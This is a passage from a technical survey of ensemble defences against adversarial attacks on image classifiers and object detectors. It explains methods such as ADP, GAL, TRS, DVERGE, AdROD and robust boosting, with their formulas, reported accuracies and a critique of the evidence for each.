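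The groups can change from image to image, which is why the method is called adaptive. On one picture of a dog, a member might give 0.1 each to car, frog and ship, and on another, 0.1 each to plane, truck and cat. Any division into equal groups gives the same loss, even if the picture looks far more like a cat than a ship.

These results treat each image separately and assume the networks can produce any scores. A real network has to produce similar scores for similar images, so training may not reach the optimum.

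### ADP's original results

Pang and colleagues trained three ResNet-20 members together on unaltered images, with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=0.5$. The members' error rates on CIFAR-10 rose from about 8.5% to 9.5%, but the ensemble's fell from 6.78% to 6.56%. On CIFAR-100, the members' error rates rose by about 4 points, while the ensemble's fell from 30.35% to 29.80%.

These are the ensembles' accuracies on CIFAR-10 under attack, in per cent:

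| Attack | No penalty | Entropy term only | Full ADP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 0.02 | 36.5 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| PGD, budget 0.01 | 23.4 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| PGD, budget 0.02 | 6.6 | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, $c=0.01$ | 45.2 | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner, $c=0.1$ | 18.8 | 19.2 | 25.6 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a change to the input that is small in Euclidean distance and raises a wrong class's logit above the true class's. A higher value of the constant $c$ gives more weight to the attack's success relative to keeping the change small.

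Most of the gain under PGD came from the entropy term. At a budget of 0.01, it accounted for 19.8 of the 25 points, and the determinant added 5.2. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the determinant accounted for about half of the gain at $c=0.01$ and nearly all of it at $c=0.1$. The two effects are hard to separate because the entropy term alone made the members' wrong-class scores much more diverse than in ordinary training.

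The budgets were small, since 0.01 is about a third of the usual 8/255, and PGD ran for only ten steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that stronger attacks at the same budget reduced the 48.4% accuracy to zero, so these figures are poor evidence that ADP makes an ensemble robust.

With five members, ADP raised accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01 from 37.4% to 44.2%, a much smaller gain than with three. Going from three members to five lowered the ADP ensemble's accuracy under this attack, although it raised the unpenalised ensemble's by 14 points. This may be partly because the entropy term is weaker. The equation for $p$ contains $\alpha/N$, so keeping $\alpha=2$ while adding two members raises the best true-class score from 0.59 to 0.75. Another possible reason is that nine wrong classes can't be divided equally among five members.

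The gains were also smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy under PGD at 0.01 rose from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes. With three members and $\alpha=2$, the optimum gives each of a member's 33 wrong classes a score of only about 0.02, compared with 0.14 on CIFAR-10, and such small scores are difficult to train on. They suggest dividing the logits by a constant during training to make the wrong-class scores larger, then removing the constant afterwards.

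ADP adds little to training time. An epoch with five members took 227 seconds with ADP and 204 without it. With 20 members, it took 744 seconds instead of 692. The 20-member test measures only computing time, because it used CIFAR-10, where the determinant for 20 members is always zero.

Pang and colleagues also combined ADP with adversarial training, using equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images. Under PGD at a budget of 0.02, adding the penalty raised accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2%. The gain was much larger without adversarial training, from 6.6% to 30.4%.

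### Moving the penalty to other images

Abe and colleagues found that extra disagreement is most harmful where members are already confident and right, which suggests applying the penalty to other images. Mehrtens and colleagues applied a similar determinant to images of random noise, using all the logits because noise has no true class. Their ensemble of five ResNet-20 members correctly classified 57.9% of heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 54.9% for ADP and 54.3% without a penalty. The corruptions were not adversarial, so the result is weak evidence about robustness to attack.

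AdvEOAP, short for adversarial ensemble training with orthogonal adversarial predictions, applies the penalty to adversarial examples. It follows from the decomposition by Guo and colleagues, in which both gradient diversity and cross diversity depend on the members' outputs under attack. Let $\delta_i$ be the worst perturbation for member $i$. The loss for one image is essentially

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(h^i(x+\delta_i),y\big) \;-\; \lambda\left[H\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h^i(x+\delta_i)\Big) + \alpha\log\det(A^\top A)\right]$$

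The columns of $A$ are the members' wrong-class scores on their own attacked images, rescaled as in ADP but to add up to 1. Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the determinant, whereas in ADP it is the weight of the entropy. For each batch, training proceeds as follows:

1. Run ten steps of PGD against each member separately, which gives every member its own altered version of each image.
2. Compute each member's class probabilities on its own version.
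3. Calculate the members' cross-entropy losses and the joint penalty from these probabilities.
4. Update every member by gradient descent on the combined loss.

The finished ensemble averages its members' logits, which makes disagreement about the wrong classes more valuable than it would be if the ensemble averaged probabilities. Suppose an attack leaves each of the three members in the four-class example with a probability of 0.3 on the true class, 0.68 on its own wrong class and 0.01 on each of the other two. Averaging probabilities gives the true class 0.30 and each wrong class 0.23. Averaging logits gives the true class about 0.71, because two members assign each wrong class only 0.01, and those low probabilities reduce its average logit sharply.

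Guo and colleagues also adapt ADP's result about the optimum. They assume that every member's loss under attack stays at or above some value $B$, so no member can give the true class a probability above $e^{-B}$, which is about 0.7 for $B=0.36$. The best solution is again for each member to divide the remaining probability equally among its own group of wrong classes. The attack helps keep the wrong-class scores from vanishing, whereas ADP relies on the entropy term for this.

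The result is exact only if the vectors have length 1, as in ADP. If their entries add up to 1 instead, a vector concentrated on one class has length 1, but one spread evenly over three classes has length 0.58. The determinant then also rewards members for concentrating on a single wrong class, which works against the entropy term. This matters little for eight members on CIFAR-10, since most of them can have only one wrong class to themselves anyway.

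A more serious limitation is that each member's scores come from a different altered image. Members that disagree on their separate images may still agree on the single image that an attacker submits. Guo and colleagues found some evidence that the disagreement carries over. In ensembles of eight members on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, attacks misled the members into a larger number of different classes when training included the penalty.

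### AdvEOAP with and without the penalty

On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues used eight ResNet-20 members, a budget of 0.03, $\lambda=10$ and $\alpha=0.02$. Under AutoPGD, one of the attacks in AutoAttack, the ensemble's accuracy was 50.83% without the penalty and 52.00% with it. The gain was more than four times its standard deviation over 50 runs, so it is probably not due to chance. The penalty increased training time by 1.3%. It also raised accuracy by 1.4 points on MNIST and about one point on Fashion-MNIST.

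Without the penalty, AdvEOAP amounts to ordinary adversarial training of eight separate networks. On this evidence, adversarial training and averaging provide nearly 98% of AdvEOAP's robust accuracy. The ablation measures only the disagreement that the penalty adds. Networks trained from different random starts already disagree to some extent, so disagreement as a whole may be worth more than one point.

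It also affects the comparison with earlier methods, the best of which under AutoPGD was ADP with adversarial training, at 44.19%. Guo and colleagues attribute AdvEOAP's 7.8-point lead to measuring diversity on attacked images, but 6.6 points remain when they remove the penalty. Most of the lead must come from something else, such as differences in the adversarial training or in how the ensembles combine their members. ADP's penalty on unaltered images may instead reduce robustness in this setting, although it increased robustness in Pang and colleagues' own tests.

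The determinant may account for less than 1.2 points of the gain, because the ablation removes the entropy term along with it. The determinant's weight is also only a fiftieth of the entropy term's, whereas in ADP it is a quarter. Guo and colleagues also show gradient diversity and cross diversity rising during training as the ensemble's adversarial loss falls. Adversarial training alone might produce the same pattern, so the curves don't establish that the penalty caused it.

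The gain also might not hold under a stronger attack. Guo and colleagues ran the ablation only under AutoPGD, and the full method's accuracy fell from 52.00% under AutoPGD to 47.88% under AutoAttack, a drop more than three times as large as the penalty's gain.

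## Reducing the transfer of attacks between members

ADP and AdvEOAP spread the members' errors over different classes, which limits the damage once an attack has misled several of them. Other methods try to stop a perturbation that fools one member from fooling the rest, mainly in two ways. One is to separate the members' input gradients, so that the direction most harmful to one member does little harm to another. The other is to use each member's weaknesses to create training images for the others. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2024 and tests small image classifiers, often with weaker attacks than AutoAttack, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

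### Gradient alignment loss

Kariyappa and Qureshi introduced the gradient alignment loss (GAL) in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of member $a$'s loss with respect to the pixels. They wanted to reduce the largest cosine between any two members' gradients. A maximum is slow to minimise because it isn't smooth, so they replaced it with an approximation:

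$$\mathrm{GAL} = \log\sum_{a<b} e^{\cos(g_a,\,g_b)}$$

The full training loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus 0.5 times GAL.

The approximation is loose because cosines can't exceed 1. Five members form ten pairs. If one pair has a cosine of 0.9 and the other nine have 0, the aligned pair gets only 21% of the weight in the gradient of GAL. The penalty therefore behaves more like an average over pairs than a maximum, and one closely aligned pair adds little to it.

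GAL also required a different activation function. The usual one, ReLU, has zero slope for negative inputs, which makes much of the input gradient zero and leaves the penalty with little to adjust. Kariyappa and Qureshi instead used leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs. They also trained on noisy copies of the images to separate the members' gradients around each image as well as at the image itself.

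The tests used ensembles of five ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10 and five transfer attacks built on a separately trained ensemble. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, the most damaging attack left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. GAL lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%. When combined with training on adversarial examples from a fixed, separately trained network, GAL raised accuracy under the most damaging attack from 65.9% to 71.3%.

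None of these attacks used the gradients of the defended ensemble. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used those gradients to attack GAL ensembles with fifty-step PGD. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, an ensemble of five GAL members was 32.2% accurate, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary ensemble, but at 0.03 its accuracy was only 0.5%. In a GAL ensemble of three, more than 80% of the adversarial examples still transferred between two of the members.

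GAL has a further problem at its optimum. With $N$ members, the loss is lowest when every pair of gradients has a cosine of $-1/(N-1)$, which is −1 for two members and −0.25 for five. Scaled to equal length, the gradients then sum to zero. If the members are also equally steep and equally confident, the averaged ensemble has no gradient at the original image. An attack that starts there has no direction to follow, even if the ensemble is vulnerable a short distance away.

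### Transfer and smoothness

*TRS* (2021), short for transferability reduced smooth ensemble, links transfer to both the angle between gradients and the smoothness of the networks. A network is $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of Euclidean distance. Suppose two members are $\beta$-smooth, their gradients are never longer than $G$, and the cosine between them is never above $S$. For a perturbation of Euclidean length up to $\epsilon$, aimed at a particular wrong class,

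$$\Pr(\text{both members are fooled}) \le \frac{L_1+L_2}{\ell_{min}-\epsilon G\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right)-\beta\epsilon^2}$$

provided that the denominator is positive. Here $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the members' average losses on unaltered inputs, and $\ell_{min}$ is the lowest loss that either member has for the attacker's chosen class on any unaltered input. The event counts only inputs that both members originally classify correctly.

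The square root arises because a single perturbation has to move along both members' gradients. If two gradients have a cosine of at most $S$, no perturbation of length $\epsilon$ can move more than $\epsilon\sqrt{(1+S)/2}$ along both. For perpendicular gradients the limit is $0.71\epsilon$, as in the earlier example of two linear members. The proof doesn't depend on which member the attacker used to build the perturbation, so the bound also covers joint attacks.

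The formula suggests that the angle between the gradients matters less than their length. Suppose each member's average loss is 0.1, $\ell_{min}$ is 3, $\epsilon G$ is 1 and the curvature term $\beta\epsilon^2$ is zero. The bound is then 20% for identical gradients and 15% for perpendicular ones. Halving the length of the identical gradients lowers their bound to 10%. If the curvature term rises to 1.2, the bound for perpendicular gradients exceeds 100% and so gives no guarantee.

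Low gradient similarity is therefore not enough to prevent transfer unless the members are also smooth. For example, two members could have finely zigzagging decision boundaries that nearly coincide, with one sloping up wherever the other slopes down. The members' gradients would be perpendicular almost everywhere, but most perturbations that crossed one boundary would also cross the other.

The bound is more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee for a real ensemble. Because $\ell_{min}$ is a minimum over all inputs, a single ambiguous image can make the denominator negative.

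*TRS* also proves a lower bound on transfer, roughly of the form $C-k\sqrt{1-S_{low}}$, where $S_{low}$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the gradients. Smoother networks have a larger $C$ and a smaller $k$, so smooth members with similar gradients must share many adversarial examples. Smoothness therefore reduces transfer reliably only if the gradients also differ. Consistent with this, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that smoothing each network separately increased transfer.

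### The TRS penalty

For each pair of members, the penalty combines the two properties:

$$\lambda_a\left|\cos(g_1,g_2)\right| + \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le r}\left(\|\nabla\ell_1(\hat x)\|_2+\|\nabla\ell_2(\hat x)\|_2\right)$$

The absolute value makes perpendicular gradients the best outcome. For two members, GAL instead favours exactly opposite gradients, so any small change that lowers one member's loss raises the other's.

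The second term penalises steepness as a practical substitute for curvature, which is harder to control directly. Six steps of PGD search near each training image for the point where the two gradients have the greatest total length, and training then shrinks both gradients there. The search radius $r$ grows during training. The complete loss is the members' average cross-entropy plus the average penalty over all pairs.

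An ablation on CIFAR-10 trained three ResNet-20 members with each term alone and with both. These are the accuracies under attack, in per cent:

| Penalty | FGSM, budget 0.04 | PGD, budget 0.02 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 35.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 |
| Smoothness only | 9.3 | 13.8 | 43.0 |
| Both | 24.9 | 15.1 | 58.1 |

With the similarity term alone, the ensemble resisted a one-step attack on 35.0% of images, but PGD defeated it on every image with half the budget. This is typical of gradient masking, since using a stronger attack shouldn't reduce the required budget that much. The smoothness term provided most of the robustness to PGD. Adding the similarity term to it raised accuracy by only 1.3 points under PGD, but by 15.1 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

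TRS also relied on its search for steep points. Without it, a version that flattened the loss only at the training images had an accuracy of 0.5% under PGD at 0.02, compared with 15.1% for the full method. Increasing the PGD steps from 50 to 1,000 lowered the full method's accuracy only to 14.5%, so its robustness probably didn't depend on stopping the attack early.

### Other gradient penalties

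In *PARL*, Alam, Datta and colleagues (2021) apply a gradient penalty to the hidden layers. For each layer, they sum the outputs of all its units, take the gradient of the sum with respect to the pixels, and penalise the cosine between two members' gradients. Their pairwise adversarially robust loss (PARL) adds up this penalty over all layers and pairs. They reason that every layer contributes to the final loss gradient, so making members differ across their layers should give more diversity than comparing only the final gradients. They compute each member's gradients once and reuse them for every pair, so the number of gradient computations grows in proportion to the number of members.

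Hidden layers are an imperfect indicator of vulnerability. In a ReLU network, doubling one hidden unit's output and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the summed gradient for that layer, so two members that compute the same function can appear different.

CLDL penalises similarity in both outputs and gradients. In Deng and Mu's comparison, which used averaging and AutoAttack, CLDL was slightly more robust than ADP and GAL on CIFAR-10 but less robust than either on CIFAR-100. These results give little support to the idea that combining output and gradient diversity is better, although the methods also differ in other ways.

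Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models*, penalise curvature itself. They start from the second-order approximation of the loss:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x)+\nabla\ell(x)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

The Hessian matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a CIFAR image, it has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries, which is too many to calculate for every training image. But the average squared length of $Hv$, for suitable random vectors $v$, equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$. Zhao and colleagues approximate $Hv$ by the difference between the gradients at two nearby points, so they don't need the full matrix. One term of their loss reduces this measure of curvature for every member, and another also uses second-order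 information to increase the angles between members.

Low curvature alone doesn't make a network robust. A linear network has no curvature, but a small perturbation can still fool it if its gradient is steep. TRS addresses steep gradients, which are the more direct cause of vulnerability. Zhao and colleagues report that their ensemble outperforms earlier ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, including under Auto-PGD.

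### How DVERGE exchanges weaknesses

DVERGE trains each member to classify images that exploit the other members' weaknesses, without constraining the members' gradients. Yang and colleagues based it on the idea that networks rely partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that people can't recognise and small perturbations can change. If two members use the same non-robust features, the same perturbation will fool both.

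To extract these features from a member, DVERGE uses two randomly chosen training images. Suppose the source image $x_s$ shows a car and the target image $x$ shows a dog. DVERGE alters the car slightly until it produces nearly the same activity as the dog in one layer of the member:

$$x'_i = \arg\min_z \left\|f_i^l(z)-f_i^l(x)\right\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

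Here $f_i^l$ is the output of layer $l$ of member $i$, before the activation function. The resulting image still looks like a car, but member $i$ tends to classify it as a dog, because the later layers receive almost the same input as they would from the dog. Yang and colleagues call this process feature distillation. It is unrelated to training a student network on a teacher's outputs.

If another member also calls the altered car a dog, the two share a weakness. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the diversity of two members by the cross-entropy for "dog" that each has on images distilled from the other. They couldn't simply maximise this measure during training, because it has no upper limit. A member could increase it forever by pushing the probability of "dog" towards zero, without learning to recognise the car. DVERGE instead trains each member to give the visible label $y_s$:

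$$\min_{f_i}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j\ne i}\ell\left(f_i(x'_j),\,y_s\right)\right]$$

The average is over random pairs of images and random layers. Yang and colleagues left out the usual loss on unaltered images because the distilled images are very close to the source images.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train every member on unaltered images, so that it has useful features to distil.
2. At the start of each epoch, choose a layer at random.
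3. For every batch of target images, draw a batch of source images.
4. Run ten steps of PGD with momentum to distil a batch of altered source images from each member.
5. Update every member once, using the images distilled from all the others and their visible labels.
6. Continue with the next batch.

A member never trains on images distilled from itself, so it can keep non-robust features that the other members don't share. These features help it classify ordinary images. Adversarial training targets each member's own weaknesses and tends to suppress such features, which lowers clean accuracy more than training on distilled images does.

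### Low transfer and joint attacks

DVERGE greatly reduced transfer in an ensemble of three. At an attack budget of 0.03, 3% to 6% of the adversarial examples that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60% to 70% for ADP. Transfer was less even in larger ensembles. With five members and a distillation budget of 0.07, 79% of the examples made for the second member fooled the fourth, and 48% of those made for the fourth fooled the second. Yang and colleagues used a smaller distillation budget of 0.05 for their main ensembles of five and eight.

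Low transfer did little to stop an attack on the ensemble as a whole. PGD on the combined output of three DVERGE members reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 2.2% at the same budget of 0.03. A possible reason is that, as in the earlier calculation for linear members, a joint attack on three members with perpendicular gradients still has 58% of its full effect on each, and ordinary members often fail at much less than the full budget. For example, an undefended ensemble of three had an accuracy of 1.1% at a budget of 0.01.

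The ensemble with the least transfer isn't always the most robust. Distilling only from the last residual block gave lower transfer than distilling from the first, but the ensemble's accuracy under PGD at 0.01 was 31.0% with the last block and 39.3% with the first. Distilling from early layers made the individual members harder to fool, which more than made up for the extra transfer.

Yang and colleagues also combined DVERGE with adversarial training, by adding each member's loss on PGD examples made against itself. These are their CIFAR-10 results for eight ResNet-20 members, in per cent:

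| Training | Clean | Transfer attacks, 0.03 | PGD on the ensemble, 0.01 | PGD on the ensemble, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| ADP | 93.4 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| GAL | 92.4 | 21.7 | 38.8 | 0.9 |
| DVERGE | 91.1 | 65.0 | 56.5 | 10.7 |
| Adversarial training | 79.4 | 74.9 | 70.9 | 48.9 |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 85.0 | 76.8 | 72.3 | 40.8 |

The transfer test was demanding for its time, because the defence had to correctly classify all 30 adversarial versions of each image. These were built on three ordinary ensembles with several attacks and two loss functions. However, the test didn't include attackers who had copied the defence. When the attacker built the examples on other DVERGE ensembles, the accuracy of an eight-member DVERGE ensemble at a perturbation size of 0.03 fell from 65.0% to 32.0%.

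Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 5.6 points and accuracy under transfer attacks by 1.9 points, but it lowered accuracy under PGD at 0.03 by 8.1 points. With three members, this drop was smaller, at 4.1 points. A likely reason is that each member has one DVERGE loss for every other member but only one adversarial loss. In an ensemble of eight, each member therefore has seven DVERGE losses and one adversarial loss, an imbalance the designer can offset by changing the weights. When Yang and colleagues halved the weight of the DVERGE losses, robustness at large budgets improved and clean accuracy fell.

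Two methods from 2024 develop the same idea. LAFED mixes features distilled from several other members in the hidden layers to give each member more varied training examples. FASTEN aims to speed up feature diversification.

### Weight diversity in object detectors

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *AdROD* that making members' weights differ was not enough to stop transfer. They defend the camera systems of self-driving cars against printed patches that hide objects such as stop signs. These systems use object detectors, networks that draw boxes around objects and label them. Because the attacker must prepare the patch in advance, AdROD changes its ensemble for every video frame.

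It does so with hypernetworks, networks that generate the weights of other networks. For each layer with original weights $\Theta$, the hypernetworks turn a random vector into two narrow matrices $A$ and $B$, and the new detector uses the weights $\Theta+BA$. Generating only these small updates reduced the hypernetworks from 635 million parameters to about 10 million. Training on ordinary images minimises both the detection error and the correlation between different detectors' weights.

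Wu and colleagues then added what they call functional diversity. The random vector that determines a detector's weights also determines how to shuffle the pixels within each 4-by-4 block. Each detector learns to process images shuffled in its own way, so each receives a different version of the same patch. They tested ten detectors on photographs of stop signs with a patch optimised against the undefended detector. They counted an attack as successful if the detector missed the sign, mislabelled it or put the bounding box in the wrong place.

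| Defence | Attack success | Detection accuracy without a patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Different weights | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Different pixel orders | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Both | 19.5% | 0.424 |

Detection accuracy here is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed objects and false detections. Strengthening the weight-diversity term stopped helping after a point, while detection accuracy kept falling. Detectors can have very different weights and still respond to the same visual pattern. The pixel shuffling changes the pattern, which may explain why the two techniques worked so much better together.

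The figures in the table come from keeping every box that any detector proposes, which adds many false detections. Wu and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy with a combiner that keeps confident detections and the uncertain ones on which the detectors disagree most. It keeps these uncertain detections because a patch that hides an object from only some detectors makes them disagree. It then adds the original detector's results. Detection accuracy without a patch rose to 0.541, and attack success stayed at 19.5%.

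This defence depends partly on secrecy. An attacker who knows how AdROD generates its detectors, but not the random vectors for a particular frame, can't follow the gradients of the ensemble in use. Wu and colleagues optimised patches on detectors they generated themselves, and the best patch succeeded 25.7% of the time. When they raised the number of detectors from two to ten, success under the same conditions fell to 15.3%. Those patches also fooled the original detector only 22.2% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the ordinary patch, so the optimisation may have failed to find good patches, and a stronger attack could do more damage.

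### Cost and exposure to joint attacks

For fixed ensembles of image classifiers, *TRS* compares both routes under the same conditions. These are its CIFAR-10 results for ensembles of three ResNet-20 members, with accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Clean | Transfer attacks, 0.03 | PGD on the ensemble, 0.01 | PGD on the ensemble, 0.02 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 91.6 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 33 |
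| GAL | 88.3 | 39.1 | 8.3 | 0.6 | 139 |
| DVERGE | 91.9 | 49.8 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 350 |
| TRS | 86.7 | 65.8 | 50.5 | 15.1 | 1,292 |

TRS was the most robust but had the lowest clean accuracy and took 3.7 times as long to train as DVERGE. At these speeds, 200 epochs take about 72 hours with TRS and 19 with DVERGE. The difference could grow with larger ensembles because TRS searches for steep points separately for each pair of members, so going from three members to eight raises the number of searches from 3 to 28. DVERGE needs only one distillation per member, although each member then trains on the images distilled from all the others. TRS did much worse than DVERGE in Deng and Mu's tests, so the ranking of the two methods isn't settled.

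The two methods are also vulnerable to joint attacks in different ways. DVERGE removes weaknesses that members share but lets each keep its own, so an attacker can combine several perturbations into one. TRS flattens the loss around every image, which makes perturbations in all directions less harmful, including those that affect several members at once. But the flattening is limited, and the TRS ensemble's accuracy fell by more than two thirds when the perturbation budget doubled from 0.01 to 0.02.

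Ordinary adversarial training was far more effective than DVERGE against joint attacks. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an ensemble of three adversarially trained members had an accuracy of 59.2% under PGD at 0.02, compared with 10.2% for DVERGE. It took 11.5 hours to train, compared with 10.5 for DVERGE. Its main drawback was lower clean accuracy, at 77.2% compared with 91.3% for DVERGE.

Separating the members' gradients adds little once the members have adversarial training. In *TRS*, adding the penalty to an adversarially trained ensemble raised accuracy under PGD from 88.4% to 90.7% at a perturbation budget of 0.01 and from 76.1% to 76.6% at 0.02. These percentages count only images that the ensemble classified correctly before the attack, so they don't reflect any loss of clean accuracy.

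## Deciding which member learns from which hard example

Ordinary adversarial training gives every altered image to every member. Other methods give members different images, or weight the same image differently for each member. Boosting trains members one after another and focuses each new member on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Interactive global adversarial training (iGAT) mostly assigns each hard example to the member that already does best on it. Collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT) gives an image extra weight in one member's training when the other members disagree about it.

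### Boosting

Boosting builds an accurate ensemble from weak learners, classifiers that need to do only slightly better than guessing. "Weak" refers to accuracy over the whole training set, not on a particular input. *Escaping Collapse* (2025), which applies the idea to training data for language models, states the condition for two classes as a weighted error of at most $\tfrac12-\beta$ for some positive $\beta$.

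The best-known version is AdaBoost, which *Isomorphic Functionalities between Ant Colony and Ensemble Learning* (2026) sets out for two classes:

1. Give each of the $n$ training examples a weight of $1/n$.
2. Train a weak learner on the weighted examples and add up the weights of its mistakes, which gives its weighted error $\epsilon_t$.
3. Give the learner a vote of $\alpha_t = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\epsilon_t}{\epsilon_t}$.
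4. Multiply the weight of each mistake by $e^{\alpha_t}$ and every other weight by $e^{-\alpha_t}$, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2 until there are enough learners, and combine them by a weighted vote.

Suppose the first learner gets three of ten examples wrong. Its weighted error is 0.3 and its vote is 0.42. After rescaling, each mistake has a weight of 0.167 and each of the other examples 0.071, so the three mistakes make up half of the weight. On the new weights, the first learner does no better than guessing, so the next learner has to differ from it to improve on that.

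### Robust weak learners

This scheme doesn't protect against an attacker, because a learner can be right on most training images and wrong on slightly altered versions of all of them. Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021), in *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness*, therefore set a stricter requirement. Its most practical form requires each learner to withstand every permitted perturbation on more than half of the training images, by weight. They proved that if training can always produce such a learner, whatever the weights, then some weighted vote of the learners is right on every training image under every permitted perturbation.

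Their algorithm for neural networks has no explicit weights. It adds one network at a time, choosing the new network $f_w$ and its multiplier $\beta$ to minimise the loss of the whole ensemble under attack:

$$\min_{\beta,\,w}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\delta}\; \ell\left(f^{(t-1)}(x_i+\delta)+\beta f_w(x_i+\delta),\; y_i\right)$$

where $f^{(t-1)}$ is the ensemble so far. The cross-entropy loss does the reweighting by itself, since images that the ensemble already classifies confidently under attack contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

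Abernethy and colleagues saved memory and time by replacing $f^{(t-1)}(x_i+\delta)$ with $f^{(t-1)}(x_i)$, the stored output on the unaltered image. This assumes that the attack doesn't affect the earlier members. If those members classify an image confidently only when it isn't attacked, the image still counts as easy, so the new member learns little from it.

On CIFAR-10, under twenty-step PGD with ten random starts and a budget of 8/255, an ensemble of five ResNet-20 members reached 45.6% accuracy and one of five ResNet-32 members reached 47.4%, compared with 46% for a single 110-layer network. On ImageNet, the same two kinds of ensemble reached 12.2% and 14% respectively, compared with 11% for a single ResNet-50. The ensembles also trained faster because their members were smaller, and on CIFAR-10 this was a clearer benefit than the gain in robustness.

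### MRBoost

A member can be useful in a vote without resisting every perturbation of an image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, based their method, MRBoost, on a weaker requirement that allows for this. They define the margin of a vote as the share of votes for the true class minus the share for the most popular wrong class. MRBoost looks for the distribution of votes $Q$ with the largest worst-case margin:

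$$\max_{Q}\;\min_{(x,y),\;y'\ne y,\;\delta}\;\left[h_Q(x+\delta)_y-h_Q(x+\delta)_{y'}\right]$$

Here $h_Q(x)_c$ is the share of votes for class $c$. The theory requires that, for any weights on combinations of an image, a wrong class and a perturbation, some member picks the true class more often than the specified wrong class by at least a fixed amount. Zhang and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient for perfect robust accuracy on the training set, and that Abernethy and colleagues' condition is strictly stronger.

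The three members in the earlier example, which each fail under a different perturbation, don't meet the stronger condition. They do meet MRBoost's condition, because however the weight is divided among the three perturbations, at least one member fails on no more than a third of it.

In its theoretical form, MRBoost works as follows:

1. Start with equal weights on all the combinations.
2. Train a member on the weighted combinations.
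3. Multiply a combination's weight by $e^{\eta}$ if the new member picks that wrong class and by $e^{-\eta}$ if it picks the true class. Leave the weight unchanged if it picks a third class.
4. Rescale the weights, return to step 2, and finally give all the members equal votes.

With two classes and no perturbations, this is AdaBoost with a different step size. Zhang and colleagues also proved that the margin approaches the best possible value as the ensemble grows, but the guarantee is very loose for images. For CIFAR, with 3,072 pixel values and perturbations of up to 8/255, their formula gives no information until the ensemble has more than 100 million members.

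The practical version can't keep weights for infinitely many perturbations, so it trains each new network like this:

1. Start from a copy of the previous member.
2. Draw a batch of training images, with every image equally likely.
3. Run PGD against the combined output of all the members so far, including the new one.
4. Update only the new member on the altered images, and repeat for 100 epochs.
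5. Freeze the new member and start the next.

This version keeps little of AdaBoost's reweighting. Images that the ensemble gets wrong appear no more often than the rest, and only the perturbations depend on the ensemble's weaknesses.

Zhang and colleagues compared MRBoost with the method of Abernethy and colleagues, which they call RobBoost, using ResNet-18 members on CIFAR-10. These are the accuracies under twenty-step PGD, in per cent, when each member starts as a copy of the previous one:

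| Members | MRBoost | RobBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.92 | 50.97 |
| 2 | 52.97 | 50.13 |
| 3 | 53.62 | 51.77 |
| 4 | 54.26 | 52.79 |
| 5 | 54.42 | 53.28 |

MRBoost was already 0.95 points ahead with one member, before any boosting. That lead probably comes from its loss, margin cross-entropy, which also lowers the scores of wrong classes. After five members the lead was 1.14 points, so the two boosting procedures added almost the same amount.

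In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from concentrating a new member on the images the ensemble still gets wrong. RobBoost normally minimises the loss of the whole ensemble, which gives those images most of the weight, while MRBoost minimises the new member's own loss. They tried both losses with each method. The ensemble's loss was better for RobBoost (53.28% compared with 52.52%) but slightly worse for MRBoost (54.00% compared with 54.42%).

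Five ResNet-18 networks trained together as one large model reached 51.73%, and a single ResNet-152 with slightly more parameters than the five reached 52.32%. Boosting therefore used its parameters better than either. The comparison did not include five separately trained networks, though, and Dbouk and Shanbhag found that such networks accounted for most of the gain in their randomised ensembles. Zhang and colleagues also tested their boosted ensembles only with PGD. Like Dbouk and Shanbhag, they broke the randomised pair of Pinot and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' attack averaged the pair's probabilities instead of its logits, which lowered accuracy from 60.72% to 37.37%.

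### When hard examples do harm

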